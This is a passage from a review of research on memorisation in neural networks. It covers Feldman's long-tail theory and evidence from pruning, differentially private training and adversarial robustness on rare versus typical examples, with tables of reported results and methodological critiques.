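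*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) makes a similar claim for image encoders, which learn from pictures without labels and which developers then adapt to particular tasks. It compares removing memorised images with removing random ones. It also reports a high overlap between the CIFAR-10 images that such encoders memorise most and those with the highest scores under Feldman's definition. An encoder that never sees labels can't memorise a wrong one, so the overlap suggests that many of the highest-scoring images are unusual as pictures and not simply mislabelled.

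### Rare features in new combinations

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* argues that memorising an example can help with data outside that example's own subpopulation. Its theory covers linear models whose inputs each contain a few features from a very long list, some so rare that they appear in only one training example.

Most training examples contain either no rare feature or exactly one. If the training targets contain no noise, the examples without a rare feature are enough to determine the weights of the common features. In an example with one rare feature, that feature's weight is then the only unknown, so fitting the example exactly gives the correct weight. A new input that combines two rare features gets the right prediction even if no training example contained both. With noisy targets, each rare feature seen only once adds an error of roughly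 the size of the noise.

The paper also tests small neural networks that predict the sum of the values of three handwritten characters. Most of the characters are MNIST digits, but ten are images from Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets. The researchers gave each of these ten images a value from 0 to 9 and used it in only one training example. Each test input contained two of the ten images, a combination that never occurred in training. The table shows the test loss for networks trained to fit the data almost exactly and for networks trained with strong weight decay, which limits memorisation.

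| How the network handles the three images | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| separately, then adds its three answers | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| separately, then combines features in a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| separately, then combines features in a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| all three together from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Networks that processed each image separately did much better when they memorised. The network that mixed the images from the start failed whether or not it memorised, so the benefit depends on the network's design. The test also reused ten Omniglot images from training. It shows that a network can recall a memorised image in a new setting, but not that it would recognise a different drawing of the same character, which is the kind of benefit Feldman's theory relies on. Weight decay may have done other damage besides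 preventing memorisation. The researchers add that memorising can hurt when a rare feature is mislabelled or happens to occur with a feature unrelated to the label.

### Tissue images

Removing difficult training images does not always lower accuracy. *Anatomy of a failure* trained ResNet50 networks to detect tumours in prostate tissue, some on colour images of stained tissue and others on infrared images of the same tissue. The study removed the hardest 5% of the training images, ranked by a combination of measures such as how late the network learned an image and how often it forgot it. Test accuracy stayed roughly the same on stained images and rose by 2.36 points on infrared images.

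The increase is small compared with the uncertainty. The average infrared accuracy over 15 ways of dividing the patients was 76.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±5 points. The paper's explanation is that hard infrared images teach the network misleading patterns, while memorising hard stained images is harmless. Neither result shows the benefit that Feldman and Zhang found.

Several differences could account for this. The researchers ranked images by hardness rather than by leave-one-out score, and they stopped training before the networks fitted every image. The training and test images also came from different patients. If a hard image is unusual because of something peculiar to one patient, no similar image will appear in the test set. In Feldman's terms it is an outlier, and memorising it does not improve test accuracy.

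### Less memorisation with higher accuracy

Some experiments seem to contradict Feldman's theorem, because networks that memorised less were about as accurate or more accurate. Feldman and Zhang discuss a 2017 paper in which Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues used regularisation to make networks less able to fit random labels. This barely reduced test accuracy on the true labels, and the proposed explanation was that memorisation is not necessary for learning.

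Feldman and Zhang reply that memorisation there meant fitting a whole dataset of random labels. The regularised networks still memorised a large share of the random labels and fitted the true training data almost perfectly. They had enough capacity left to memorise the rare examples in real data, which is all that Feldman's theorem requires. A network would contradict the theorem only if it left rare true labels unfitted and was just as accurate on new images.

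More recent work on random labels bears on subpopulation coupling, Feldman's assumption that a network's answer on a training image carries over to similar new ones. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The networks agreed on the training images. On new images, each became more confident during training, but they disagreed with one another and their accuracy stayed near chance. If each network had given a new image the label of the most similar training image, by a shared similarity measure, their answers would have agreed. But most CIFAR-10 images have many similar neighbours, and random labelling gives those neighbours conflicting labels. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about coupling for a rare image with a true label, for which the high-influence pairs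 are more direct evidence.

Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, measured leave-one-out scores for networks of different sizes, using 400 random subsets for each size. On CIFAR-100 the average score rose with depth up to 20 layers, because training accuracy grew faster than held-out accuracy. It then fell slightly, because the deeper networks already fitted nearly all the training images while their held-out accuracy continued to improve. These networks could predict more labels from the other images and so memorised less, which is compatible with Feldman's account.

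Lukasik and colleagues' results on distillation are harder to reconcile with the theory. In distillation, a small student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher network instead of learning from the labels alone. The students memorised less than ordinary networks of the same size and were more accurate on new images. Part of the drop in memorisation does not conflict with Feldman's argument, because it came from higher held-out accuracy. The rest came from lower training accuracy, so the students did better on new images despite leaving some training labels unfitted.

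The drop was concentrated in images whose memorisation scores rise with network size. These make up only 17.5% of the training set, but they accounted for 97% of the images that a 32-layer student with a 110-layer teacher memorised less. Many of the examples that Lukasik and colleagues looked at were ambiguous or mislabelled, such as a photograph labelled "sunflower" that also shows a bee. They suggest that not memorising these images leaves the student more capacity for easier ones.

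Distillation seems to reduce memorisation mostly where labels are doubtful, so the teacher's outputs must contain some information about which labels those are. Feldman's basic model rules out such information. This selective reduction weakens the claim that an algorithm must memorise useless examples to memorise useful ones, but it does not contradict the claim that memorising rare, correctly labelled images helps.

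The evidence for this selectivity has limits. Lukasik and colleagues judged the images by looking at a sample and did not count the wrong labels. The grouping also depends on the minimum difference that counts as a change in score. They used 0.05, about the largest standard deviation possible for a score estimated from 400 networks. Raising the minimum to 0.10 increases the share of images with rising scores from 17.5% to 29.8%.

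### Memorised exceptions to a shortcut

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, describe how memorisation can make a network worse. In their example, a network is trained on photographs of cows and camels, 90% of which show the animal against its usual background, cows on grass and camels on sand. The background is easier to learn than the animal, so the network learns it first and gets 90% of the training images right. It still has to fit the exceptions, such as cows on sand, either by learning what the animals look like or by memorising details unique to each photograph.

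Bayat and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier with enough such details relies on the background and memorises the exceptions. This fits every training image, so training does not lead it to learn about the animals. Without those details, the same classifier has to learn to recognise the animals, and it then labels new photographs correctly.

If the backgrounds in new photographs are evenly mixed, as in Bayat and colleagues' test data, a classifier that relies on the background is right half of the time. If 90% of the backgrounds match the animal, as in training, it is right 90% of the time, while a classifier that had learned the animals would be right almost always. In this example, memorisation therefore lowers accuracy by about 10 percentage points even when the new data come from the same source as the training data.

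Memorising exceptions can stop a network trained by gradient descent from finding the rule that would have predicted them, since the network uses the same weights to fit training labels and to predict unseen points. Feldman's theorem does not allow for this, because it treats an algorithm's guesses about unseen points as independent of which training labels it fits.

Bayat and colleagues' remedy is to estimate what a network that had not trained on a given image would predict for it, and to give more weight in training to the images where this prediction is wrong. They tested it on four datasets in which an irrelevant feature correlates with the label. In one, for example, most photographs of water birds have water in the background. The table gives average accuracy and accuracy on the group where the model does worst, such as water birds on land.

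| Dataset | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Their method, average | Their method, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 97.3% | 72.6% | 90.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 95.6% | 47.2% | 92.4% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 82.4% | 67.9% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 83.1% | 69.5% | 84.3% | 74.0% |

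The method improved accuracy on the worst-performing group in every dataset, but ordinary training had higher average accuracy on three of the four. On these benchmarks, relying on a shortcut and memorising the exceptions mainly harmed small groups. The comparison does not isolate the effect of memorisation, because the method also changes how much each image counts in training.

Bayat and colleagues agree that memorisation can sometimes help or even be essential, citing Feldman and Zhang's results. Their own example of "good" memorisation, a model that learns the right curve and also stores the noise in each training point, shows that memorisation can be harmless, but not that it improves predictions.

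In their analysis of Waterbirds, water birds on land had higher estimated memorisation scores than water birds on water after ordinary training. With the new method, scores were lower overall and similar for both groups. A network could therefore predict the labels of water birds on land from the other photographs, but only if it relied on the bird rather than the background. Zheng and Jiang similarly found, in text and images, that the parts of an example their models memorised most tended to be those that pointed to the wrong label, such as the words of praise in a negative review. Some high scores may therefore come from a shortcut the network has learned, and a network that learned a better rule would not need to memorise those examples.

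## How much harder tail examples are, and what pruning and privacy do to them

In almost any experiment that uses memorisation scores, tail examples are harder to classify than typical ones, but this follows from how the score is defined and is not evidence about rarity. When networks fit nearly all of their training images, an image's score is about one minus its held-out accuracy, which is how often networks trained without that image classify it correctly. An image above Feldman and Zhang's threshold of 0.25 therefore has a held-out accuracy below about 75%, and an image with a score of 0.9 has a held-out accuracy of about 10%.

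To find out whether rare examples are harder, researchers have to identify them by something other than difficulty, such as label counts or human judgement. They can also restrict how much a network memorises and see which examples it then gets wrong. If Feldman's theory is right, accuracy should fall most on rare subpopulations. Researchers have looked for this effect after pruning, which removes weights from a network, and after differentially private training, which limits what a network can learn from any single example.

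### Images that pruned networks classify differently

Developers prune networks so that they need less memory and computation. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019, revised 2021), Hooker, Courville and colleagues studied which images and classes this harms. During training they gradually set the smallest weights to zero, until 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of all weights were zero. They trained 30 networks at each level and 30 unpruned ones, to separate the effect of pruning from chance differences between training runs.

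They flagged a test image if the label that the unpruned networks chose most often differed from the one that the pruned networks chose most often. They also tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy. The table shows the results for ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images.

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes that changed significantly | Flagged test images | Unpruned networks' accuracy on the flagged images |
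|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.68% | – | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 | 26.21% |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 | 28.74% |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 | 32.06% |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 | 39.81% |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by only about four points, yet accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed significantly relative to the average. Some of these classes gained, but the average loss was larger than the average gain. Hooker and colleagues tested at the 5% level, so about 50 classes would pass by chance. The 68 classes that passed at 30% pruning are therefore hardly more than noise, but 637 is far too many to be due to chance. Many of the changes may still be small, since 30 networks per group are enough to detect small ones. ImageNet's classes are similar in size, so class size can't explain much of the pattern.

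The unpruned networks correctly classified 39.81% of the images flagged at 90% pruning, against 76.75% of the whole test set. Flagging an image doesn't involve its correct label, so selection doesn't guarantee this gap the way it does for high-score images. But it does favour borderline images. Suppose each network gives an image the correct label with probability 0.6 and one particular wrong label otherwise. Two groups of 30 networks, trained identically, would then have different most common answers nearly a quarter of the time. With a probability of 0.9, this would almost never happen.

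The results for light pruning fit this explanation. Removing only 10% of the weights hardly changes a network, so the flagged images are mostly ones on which the unpruned networks were already split, and those networks got just 26.14% of them right. Heavier pruning also changes the answers to images that unpruned networks usually got right, so the unpruned networks' accuracy on the flagged images rises. Hooker and colleagues also stored the weights with 16 bits instead of 32, which left accuracy at 76.65% and still flagged 2,019 images. Perhaps 2,000 of the 5,136 images flagged at 90% pruning are therefore ones on which any two groups of networks would disagree. On CelebA, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair, the unpruned networks got 50.41% of the flagged images right, about what guessing would give.

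Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 ImageNet images, about half of them flagged, without saying which were flagged. The participants judged the label wrong, or the picture insufficient to confirm it, for 20.05% of the flagged images and 8.90% of the others. Flagged images more often contained several objects (59.15% against 39.53%) and far more often required a choice between closely related categories, such as rock crab and fiddler crab (43.55% against 8.9%). Blur, overlaid text and similar damage were about equally common in both groups.

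People also found the flagged images harder, though mostly for reasons other than rarity. A photograph that shows both a canoe and a paddle has two reasonable labels even if such photographs are common. Hooker and colleagues found that the flagged CelebA images more often had low-frequency attributes, and concluded that unpruned networks use most of their capacity to encode uncommon examples. The human study supports the narrower claim that pruning changes a network's answers on images that are ambiguous, mislabelled or require fine distinctions.

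### Pruning and rare diseases

Medical images give a more direct test, because researchers can count how often each disease occurs. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, used chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The X-ray training set had 44,625 images with no finding and 88 of pneumomediastinum (air in the centre of the chest). The most common skin lesion had 10,944 training images and the rarest had 203.

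Khalid and colleagues pruned two convolutional networks with four methods, removing up to 95% of the weights. Two of the methods pruned a fully trained network, one by removing the smallest weights and the other by removing random ones. For the other two, SNIP and GraSP, they used gradients to choose which weights to remove, then trained the remaining network on the medical images. They measured average precision for each disease, which is high when the network ranks images with the disease above images without it.

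With every method, rarer diseases generally lost 20% of their average precision at lighter pruning than common ones did, and they lost more of it at 95% pruning. Performance declined most gradually with SNIP, while removing the smallest weights did little harm at first and then caused a sudden collapse. This doesn't show that SNIP chooses weights better, since only the networks pruned with it could adapt through further training.

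The pattern is strong evidence that rare classes lose more, because class frequency does not depend on any network's accuracy. The measure somewhat exaggerates the difference, though. A fall in average precision from 0.10 to 0.08 is a 20% loss, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 is a loss of about 17%, and a rare disease is more likely to start with a low value. The estimates for the rarest classes are also noisy, since the least common disease in the X-ray test set has only 55 images. Khalid and colleagues suggest that networks develop several overlapping ways to recognise a common disease and only a few for a rare one, so pruning is more likely to remove something essential for recognising the rare one, but they did not test this directly.

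### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a trained model reveals little about any single training example. A training algorithm A satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set E of possible trained models,

Pr[A(S) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) is in E] + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance, typically one in 100,000 or less, and ε is the privacy budget. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

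The usual way to train a network under this guarantee is a variant of stochastic gradient descent called DP-SGD. At each step it does the following:

1. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
2. It shortens (clips) any gradient longer than a fixed limit.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and updates the weights with the result.

Clipping limits how much one example can change the network, and the noise hides what remains of its effect.

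If E is the set of models that label example i correctly, the inequality limits how much training on that example can raise the chance of a correct answer, and so limits its memorisation score. When the label is one of ten and can't be predicted from the other data, training on the example with ε = 1 can raise that chance from 10% to at most 27%, so the score is at most about 0.17. Feldman shows that a much weaker guarantee, which protects only the label and only a single prediction, is enough to limit memorisation in this way.

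### Which examples private training gets wrong

Carlini and colleagues ranked images by how well the dataset represents them, using five measures, one of which relies on private training. For this measure, they trained a series of networks with increasing privacy budgets (ε). An image's rank was the smallest ε at which a private network classified it correctly, provided that at least 90% of the less private networks did so too. The images classified correctly only with the weakest privacy were mostly unusual or odd, such as strangely drawn 3s in MNIST and aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 that look little like other aeroplanes. People also tended to pick low-ranked images as the least representative.

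Feldman takes these results as evidence that private networks are less accurate because they cannot memorise the tail. Early private networks lost a lot of accuracy. He cites some that reached 98% on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the same networks without privacy reached 99.2% and 92.8%. But a network that is worse for any reason will usually fail on the hardest images first, so the ranking alone can't show that lost memorisation caused the errors. Carlini and colleagues add that some of these errors may be acceptable, because rare examples are the hardest to keep private.

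### The cost to small groups

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) made one digit rare by cutting the number of 8s in the MNIST training set from 5,851 to 500. They left about 6,000 of each other digit and compared accuracy on 8s with accuracy on 2s.

| Training | Accuracy on 8s (500 training images) | Accuracy on 2s (about 6,000) |
|---|---|---|
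| ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| private (ε = 6.23) | 77% | 98% |

Private training lowered accuracy by one percentage point on the common digit and by 20 points on the rare digit, 8. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on 8s only to 93%, so most of the drop came from combining them.

A batch of 256 images contains only two or three 8s, compared with nearly 30 of each other digit, so the network keeps making large errors on the 8s and their gradients are long. After 60 epochs of private training, the average gradient length was about 110 for the 8s and 11 for the common digits. With a clipping limit of 1, a typical 8 kept less than a hundredth of its gradient and a typical common digit about a tenth. The noise was the same size for every class, so it obscured the two or three clipped 8s far more than the 30 examples of another digit. Training for longer did not close the gap. Larger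 batches narrowed it but used more of the privacy budget. With only 50 training images of 8s, the private network could not learn the digit at all with ε below 10.

Counting the images avoids the circularity of memorisation scores, but networks also easily confuse 8 with 3 and 9, so the comparison with 2 mixes rarity with difficulty. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found a similar pattern in 60,000 photographs of plants and animals. The private network almost matched the ordinary one on large classes, such as the 20,574 birds, and did much worse on small ones. However, both networks did well on reptiles, a fairly small class.

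Their result for faces is weaker evidence about the effect of rarity. Private training lowered accuracy more for 500 darker-skinned faces than for 29,500 lighter-skinned ones, but the two sets came from different collections, so other differences between the photographs may have contributed. To speed up training on tweets in African-American English, they had added an emoji that gave away the answer in 90% of cases.

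### Feldman's account of the cost

Feldman explains both effects by supposing that pruning and privacy put a cap on memorisation. Let γ be the cap, so that no training example has a memorisation score above γ. If the other data make the most likely label of a singleton correct with probability p, a capped algorithm gets that singleton right at most p + γ of the time, even after training on it. Without label noise, his lower bound on the error that the cap adds is

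added error ≥ τ₁ × (number of singletons) × (1 − p − γ)

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a singleton. Feldman works this out for ten equally likely labels, frequencies that follow Zipf's law and γ = 1/2, so the last factor is 0.4.

| Subpopulations (N) | Training examples (n) | Singletons, as a share of training examples | Best possible error | Error added by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
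| 5,000 | 50,000 | 2% | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 13% | 0.113 | 0.035 |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 12% | 0.107 | 0.031 |

In the first case there are about 1,020 singletons, each with an expected frequency of about 1.8/n. The cap therefore adds about 1,020 × 1.8/50,000 × 0.4, or 0.015.

Suppose that a dataset of 60,000 examples combines a group like the one in the first row with a group like the one in the second. The smaller group loses more than twice as many points of accuracy, although the algorithm treats all examples alike. The number of subpopulations also matters. If two groups have 50,000 examples each, but one has five times as many subpopulations, that group loses about twice as many points. In both cases, the group that loses fewer points has the larger proportional increase in error. In the first case, the larger group's error nearly doubles, from 1.8% to 3.3%, while the smaller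 group's error rises by less than a third, from 11.3% to 14.8%.

It is less clear that such a cap explains the experiments. Hooker and colleagues compared predictions and accuracy, not memorisation scores, so applying the cap to their results means assuming that pruning limits memorisation. Lukasik and colleagues lend that assumption some support, because they found lower average memorisation scores in shallow networks than in somewhat deeper ones.

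Private training does impose a cap, but its size depends on ε. In Feldman's example, a cap of 1/2 corresponds to ε = ln 6, or about 1.8. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used ε = 6.23 for the digits. At that level the guarantee would allow a network to fit an unpredictable label 99.8% of the time, so the theorem doesn't require any noticeable loss. The loss must come from the way DP-SGD achieves privacy, which restricts learning much more than the guarantee requires.

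The 8s also differ from singletons in needing little memorisation. The ordinary network got 97% of new 8s right, so the average memorisation score of the training 8s was at most about 0.03. Private training still lowered accuracy on 8s by 20 points, so an ordinary network could have classified most of the images the private one got wrong by learning from the other 8s, without memorising anything about a close relative. Feldman notes that his bound extends to subpopulations with a few examples, because the privacy parameter for changing ℓ labels at once is ℓε, but for 500 examples the bound is too weak to limit accuracy. Clipping and noise evidently harm the learning of shared patterns in small groups as well as the memorisation of single labels.

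### Newer work on private training

Later studies find that private training lowers accuracy, but their results differ on whether small groups always lose more. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested this on six datasets with ε = 5, comparing groups such as men and women in census data and people with and without glasses in CelebA. Overall performance fell on every measure. The gap between groups widened on some datasets but not others, and the result also depended on the measure. For example, when they predicted income from census data, private training widened the gap between the sexes in accuracy but not in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people.

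A 2023 study suggested that the unequal loss of accuracy largely disappears if developers choose settings such as the learning rate for private training instead of copying them from an ordinary network. Demelius and colleagues found that such tuning often gave a better balance between accuracy and fairness but did not reliably remove the gap. Tuning also leaks some information about the training data, and the stated ε usually doesn't include this leak.

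Demelius and colleagues review two further explanations. One study found that even an over-represented group can lose more than others if its data are more complex and produce longer gradients. Another concluded that clipping does harm mainly by changing the direction of the average gradient, and proposed scaling all gradients by the same factor instead. Demelius and colleagues found that this method was also sensitive to its settings. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) warns that adjusting the clipping limit automatically can still disadvantage groups with long gradients, and proposes bounding the adjustment for minority groups and groups that are easy to confuse.

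*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* comes closer to Feldman's question because it concerns unusual images within a class. The researchers ranked MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images by how much each adds to the variation within its class, and trained networks with and without differential privacy (ε = 8 for the private ones). The non-private networks did about equally well on images from the top and bottom of the ranking, but the private networks did clearly worse on the images that add the most variation. Since the non-private networks had little trouble with either group, the gap is unlikely to arise only because some images are harder in general, as could be the case with Carlini and colleagues' ranking.

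Variation within a class isn't the same as rarity, however. An unusually bright photograph can add a lot of variation even if its subject is common. The paper also shows theoretically that noise raises an upper bound on the error for tail images faster than it raises an upper bound for all images, but a higher upper bound doesn't prove a higher error.

Pre-training on public data can reduce the accuracy lost to private training. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports that large pre-trained models, fine-tuned privately, came within a few percent of the best non-private accuracy on four datasets, two of them medical. On the medical tasks, the gaps between demographic groups were no larger than for non-private models. This is compatible with Feldman's theory, since a model that already has useful features can predict more labels without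 memorising them. But demographic groups are usually far larger than the subpopulations in his argument, so equal results for them are weak evidence about the tail. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also used networks pre-trained on ImageNet in their experiments on faces and species, and still found large gaps.

The benefit of pre-training seems to depend on how similar the public and private data are. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves, for a small class of networks, that the bound on the error after private fine-tuning grows as the features of the two datasets diverge, and that pre-training can do worse than starting from scratch. It also repeats the criticism that earlier experiments often used similar data for both stages, such as ImageNet followed by CIFAR-10. Private training from scratch remains rare for language models. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social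 Bias in LLMs?* (May 2026) described VaultGemma-1B as the only publicly available language model pre-trained with DP-SGD.

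## Robustness of tail and typical examples

Training on a rare photograph can make a network more accurate on similar photographs, but it may not help the network recognise them after an attack. Researchers have claimed that tail test images are less robust than typical ones, that training on tail images adds little robustness even on similar test images, and that training on tail images makes typical test images less robust. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

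### Tail test images under attack

Xu and colleagues used adversarial training to train a ResNet18 and the wider WRN28 on CIFAR-100. They attacked the images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in many small steps that each increase the network's error, within the usual limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel.

They measured accuracy separately on atypical test images, each strongly influenced by at least one high-score training image, and on typical ones, which ordinary networks nearly always get right. The table shows both accuracies for one ResNet18 at two points in its training.

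| Test images | Clean accuracy, around epoch 80 | Robust accuracy, around epoch 80 | Clean accuracy, near the end | Robust accuracy, near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 56.9% | 27.4% | 57.8% | 21.9% |
| typical | 90.6% | 59.0% | 88.3% | 51.0% |
| atypical | 29.5% | 7.7% | 40.1% | 8.3% |

Xu and colleagues compared five training methods on CIFAR-100, and none exceeded 10.9% robust accuracy on the atypical images. On 50 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they halved the attack limit, and plain adversarial training reached 80 to 85% robust accuracy on typical images and 9 to 10% on atypical ones. The gap is large and consistent, but part of it exists before any attack, since clean accuracy on typical and atypical CIFAR-100 images differs by about 50 percentage points.

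Carlini and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks without any defence. They ranked images by the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer, and this ranking agreed closely with their rankings that involve no attack. Images that the dataset represents well therefore tend to need larger perturbations. One exception is the 1s in MNIST, which networks classified with very high confidence even though small perturbations could change their answers.

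These results for attacks may not hold for common corruptions such as sensor noise, which neither group tested. An attack pushes every pixel in the most harmful direction, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. For a linear classifier that gives equal weight to all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image, an attack moves the score about 55 times (√3,072) as far as random changes of the same size typically do. A tail image that fails under attack could therefore survive a lot of noise. If tail images lie closer to the boundary between classes, they should still fail before typical ones as the noise grows, but the gap could be much smaller. The effects of blur and fog are harder to predict, because they remove detail that a network may need to recognise a rare image.

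### What tail training images add

Xu and colleagues' two networks, ResNet18 and WRN28, correctly classified nearly all of their atypical training images when these were unaltered. On attacked copies of the same images, ResNet18 was right about 80% of the time and WRN28 about 100%. Little of this robustness carried over to similar test images. Over 200 epochs, accuracy on unaltered atypical test images rose to about 40%, while accuracy on attacked copies stayed near 10% throughout. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

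Xu and colleagues argue that each rare subpopulation has too few examples for a classifier to become robust on it. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a classifier needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate.

A classifier trained on a single example can be accurate but easy to fool. Suppose an image has 10,000 values, each the sum of a signal and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The signal has size 0.17, and its sign depends on which of two classes the image belongs to. A classifier that compares new images with its one training example gets more than 99% of them right, because the weak signals add up. But it also gives weight to the noise in that example, so an attacker can fool it on an average new image by changing each value by about 0.04. If the classifier averages 100 examples, most of the noise cancels, and the attacker has to change each value by about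 0.17.

Xu and colleagues' evidence that tail training images add little robustness comes from results recorded during training. They did not test networks trained without the atypical images on the atypical test set. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared networks trained with and without hard images, but they measured accuracy on the whole test set. They scored hardness by counting how often a network misclassified a training image during the first 90 epochs, a substitute for leave-one-out scores that needs less computation.

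One study took the 5,000 hardest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and left them unchanged, gave them random labels or removed them. It then trained networks adversarially and tested them with adaptive auto attack, a strong automated attack.

| The 5,000 hardest images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| kept with their own labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| kept with random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
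| removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

Replacing the labels of these images with random ones lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points but robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. Random labels on the 5,000 easiest images, by contrast, lowered robust accuracy throughout training. The results were similar with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against consistency under attack.

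Lee and colleagues also trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images, with different attack limits.

| Attack limit (brightness levels) | Easiest 10,000: clean | Easiest 10,000: robust | Hardest 10,000: clean | Hardest 10,000: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 78.46% | – | 77.60% | – |
| 2 | 75.66% | 62.00% | 45.47% | 22.54% |
| 4 | 69.65% | 51.51% | 32.17% | 9.04% |
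| 8 | 61.63% | 39.56% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

In ordinary training, the hardest images were almost as useful as the easiest. In adversarial training, they became much less useful as the limit on perturbation size grew. At the usual limit of 8, the network trained on them did worse under attack than random guessing, which would get 10% right.

Another test by Lee and colleagues is weaker evidence. Networks reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images after training on them, and 0% without it. They had picked these images because networks kept getting them wrong, so very low accuracy is unsurprising for networks that never saw them.

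### Whether tail images harm typical ones

Xu and colleagues also trained networks on the typical CIFAR-100 images plus a varying share of the atypical ones. On the typical test images, the ResNet18 reached 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy when trained without atypical images, but 85% and 44% when trained with all of them. In ordinary training, adding the atypical images did no harm, and clean accuracy on typical CIFAR-100 test images rose slightly.

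The design makes harm easier to detect than benefit, because the typical test set excludes any image on which an atypical training image has a clear influence. Adding the atypical images may also have changed the class balance, since some classes have more of them than others.

Xu and colleagues suggest this happens because some atypical images resemble another class, such as the plate that looks like an apple. A network that learns to call this plate a plate may start to confuse apples with plates. To test this, they compared the networks' internal features for typical images from different classes. In the ResNet18, the average distance between these features fell from 0.66 without atypical images to 0.59 with all of them. They call this measure cosine distance, but their printed formula is for cosine similarity. If they used the printed formula, the classes moved further apart, which would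 contradict their explanation.

They suggest that the harm appears only in adversarial training because this training makes networks rely on features that are meaningful to people, such as the plate's shape. The training objective alone may explain the harm. Ordinary training optimises for the right answer on the plate itself, while adversarial training optimises for it on every image within the attack limit, which covers more of the space around the apples.

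Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a related result for wrong labels. Suppose that a share c of the data lies in K small balls of radius ρ, each containing only one class and at least a share c₂/K of the data. A share η of the training labels is wrong. If the number of training examples is at least

(K / (η c₂)) × ln(K/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels can be fooled on a share c of the data by perturbations of size 2ρ. The reason is that every ball probably contains a mislabelled training point, and an attacker can move any other point in the ball onto it. With 100 equally common balls that cover all the data, 1% wrong labels and δ = 0.05, about 76,000 examples are enough to make every input vulnerable. The classifier's clean accuracy may still be nearly perfect.

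Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST by giving random labels to a growing share of the training images, and error under attack rose much faster than error on clean images. In a simpler task with noisy copies of two digits, most of the successful adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training points of the other class. The theorem hardly applies to photographs, because two different pictures of frogs nearly always differ by far more than an attacker is allowed to change. It is also about wrong labels, so it supports the claim about tail images only for tail images that lie among images of another class, like the plate.

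Carlini and colleagues ranked images by how well the dataset represents them, then trained ordinary networks on slices of 5,000 images from the ranking. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on well-represented images were about twice as robust as those trained on outliers, measured by the average perturbation needed to fool them. They found no significant difference on MNIST, where they consider almost all of the images good.

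Networks trained on the well-represented slices were only about as robust as a network trained on the whole dataset, outliers included. Outliers may therefore do little harm when there are plenty of other images, or the extra data may make up for that harm. About 10% of the 5,000 worst outliers were also memorised exceptions, a group that includes wrong labels. In their other experiments with slices, Carlini and colleagues ranked images by the smallest perturbation that changed the network's prediction. If they did so here, the well-represented slices consisted of images far from the decision boundary, which would favour the result.

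Li and colleagues conclude in their survey that memorising atypical images undermines adversarial robustness. The evidence is better for adversarial training than for ordinary training, though some of the apparent harm under adversarial training may come from differences between classes. When Lee and colleagues dropped the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 53.36%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Dropping the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. The gain shrank once they dropped more than 20% of the images, and dropping the hardest 10% produced no gain at an attack limit of 2.

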